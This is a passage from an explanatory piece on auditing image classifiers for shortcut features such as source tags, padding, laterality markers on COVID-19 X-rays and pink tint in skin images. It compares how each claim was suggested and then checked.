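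Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a related method for chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. The method uses a generator to search for separate attributes that influence a classifier, and a panel of experts from several fields reviews each one. This takes much less work than describing hundreds of pairs, but the experts' interpretation of an attribute has to hold for images they haven't seen. The same is true when crowd workers label a network's internal features.

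### Edits and outside data compared

The audits differ in what first suggested the claim and in how the researchers checked it.

| Claim | Suggested by | Checked by editing | Tested on pictures from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier uses the source tag | single heatmaps, then clusters | selected pictures | no |
| Aeroplane network uses padding | clusters of heatmaps | all test pictures | no |
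| COVID-19 networks use laterality markers | saliency maps and generated X-rays | marker swaps, with random patches as a control | yes, half of performance lost |
| Skin classifiers use a pink tint | counts by two dermatologists | all 20,260 dermatoscope pictures | only overall accuracy |

Only the skin claim began with a count of named concepts, and the colour test confirmed the direction of the claimed effect but not its size. The COVID-19 claim has the best support from outside data, although that test measures the combined effect of all the shortcuts. To measure how much of the loss in performance comes from the markers, researchers could cover them in every X-ray, retrain the networks and test them at the other hospitals again. If the networks then lost a quarter of their performance instead of half, and did as well as before on X-rays from the same sources as their training data, the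 markers would account for about half of the loss.
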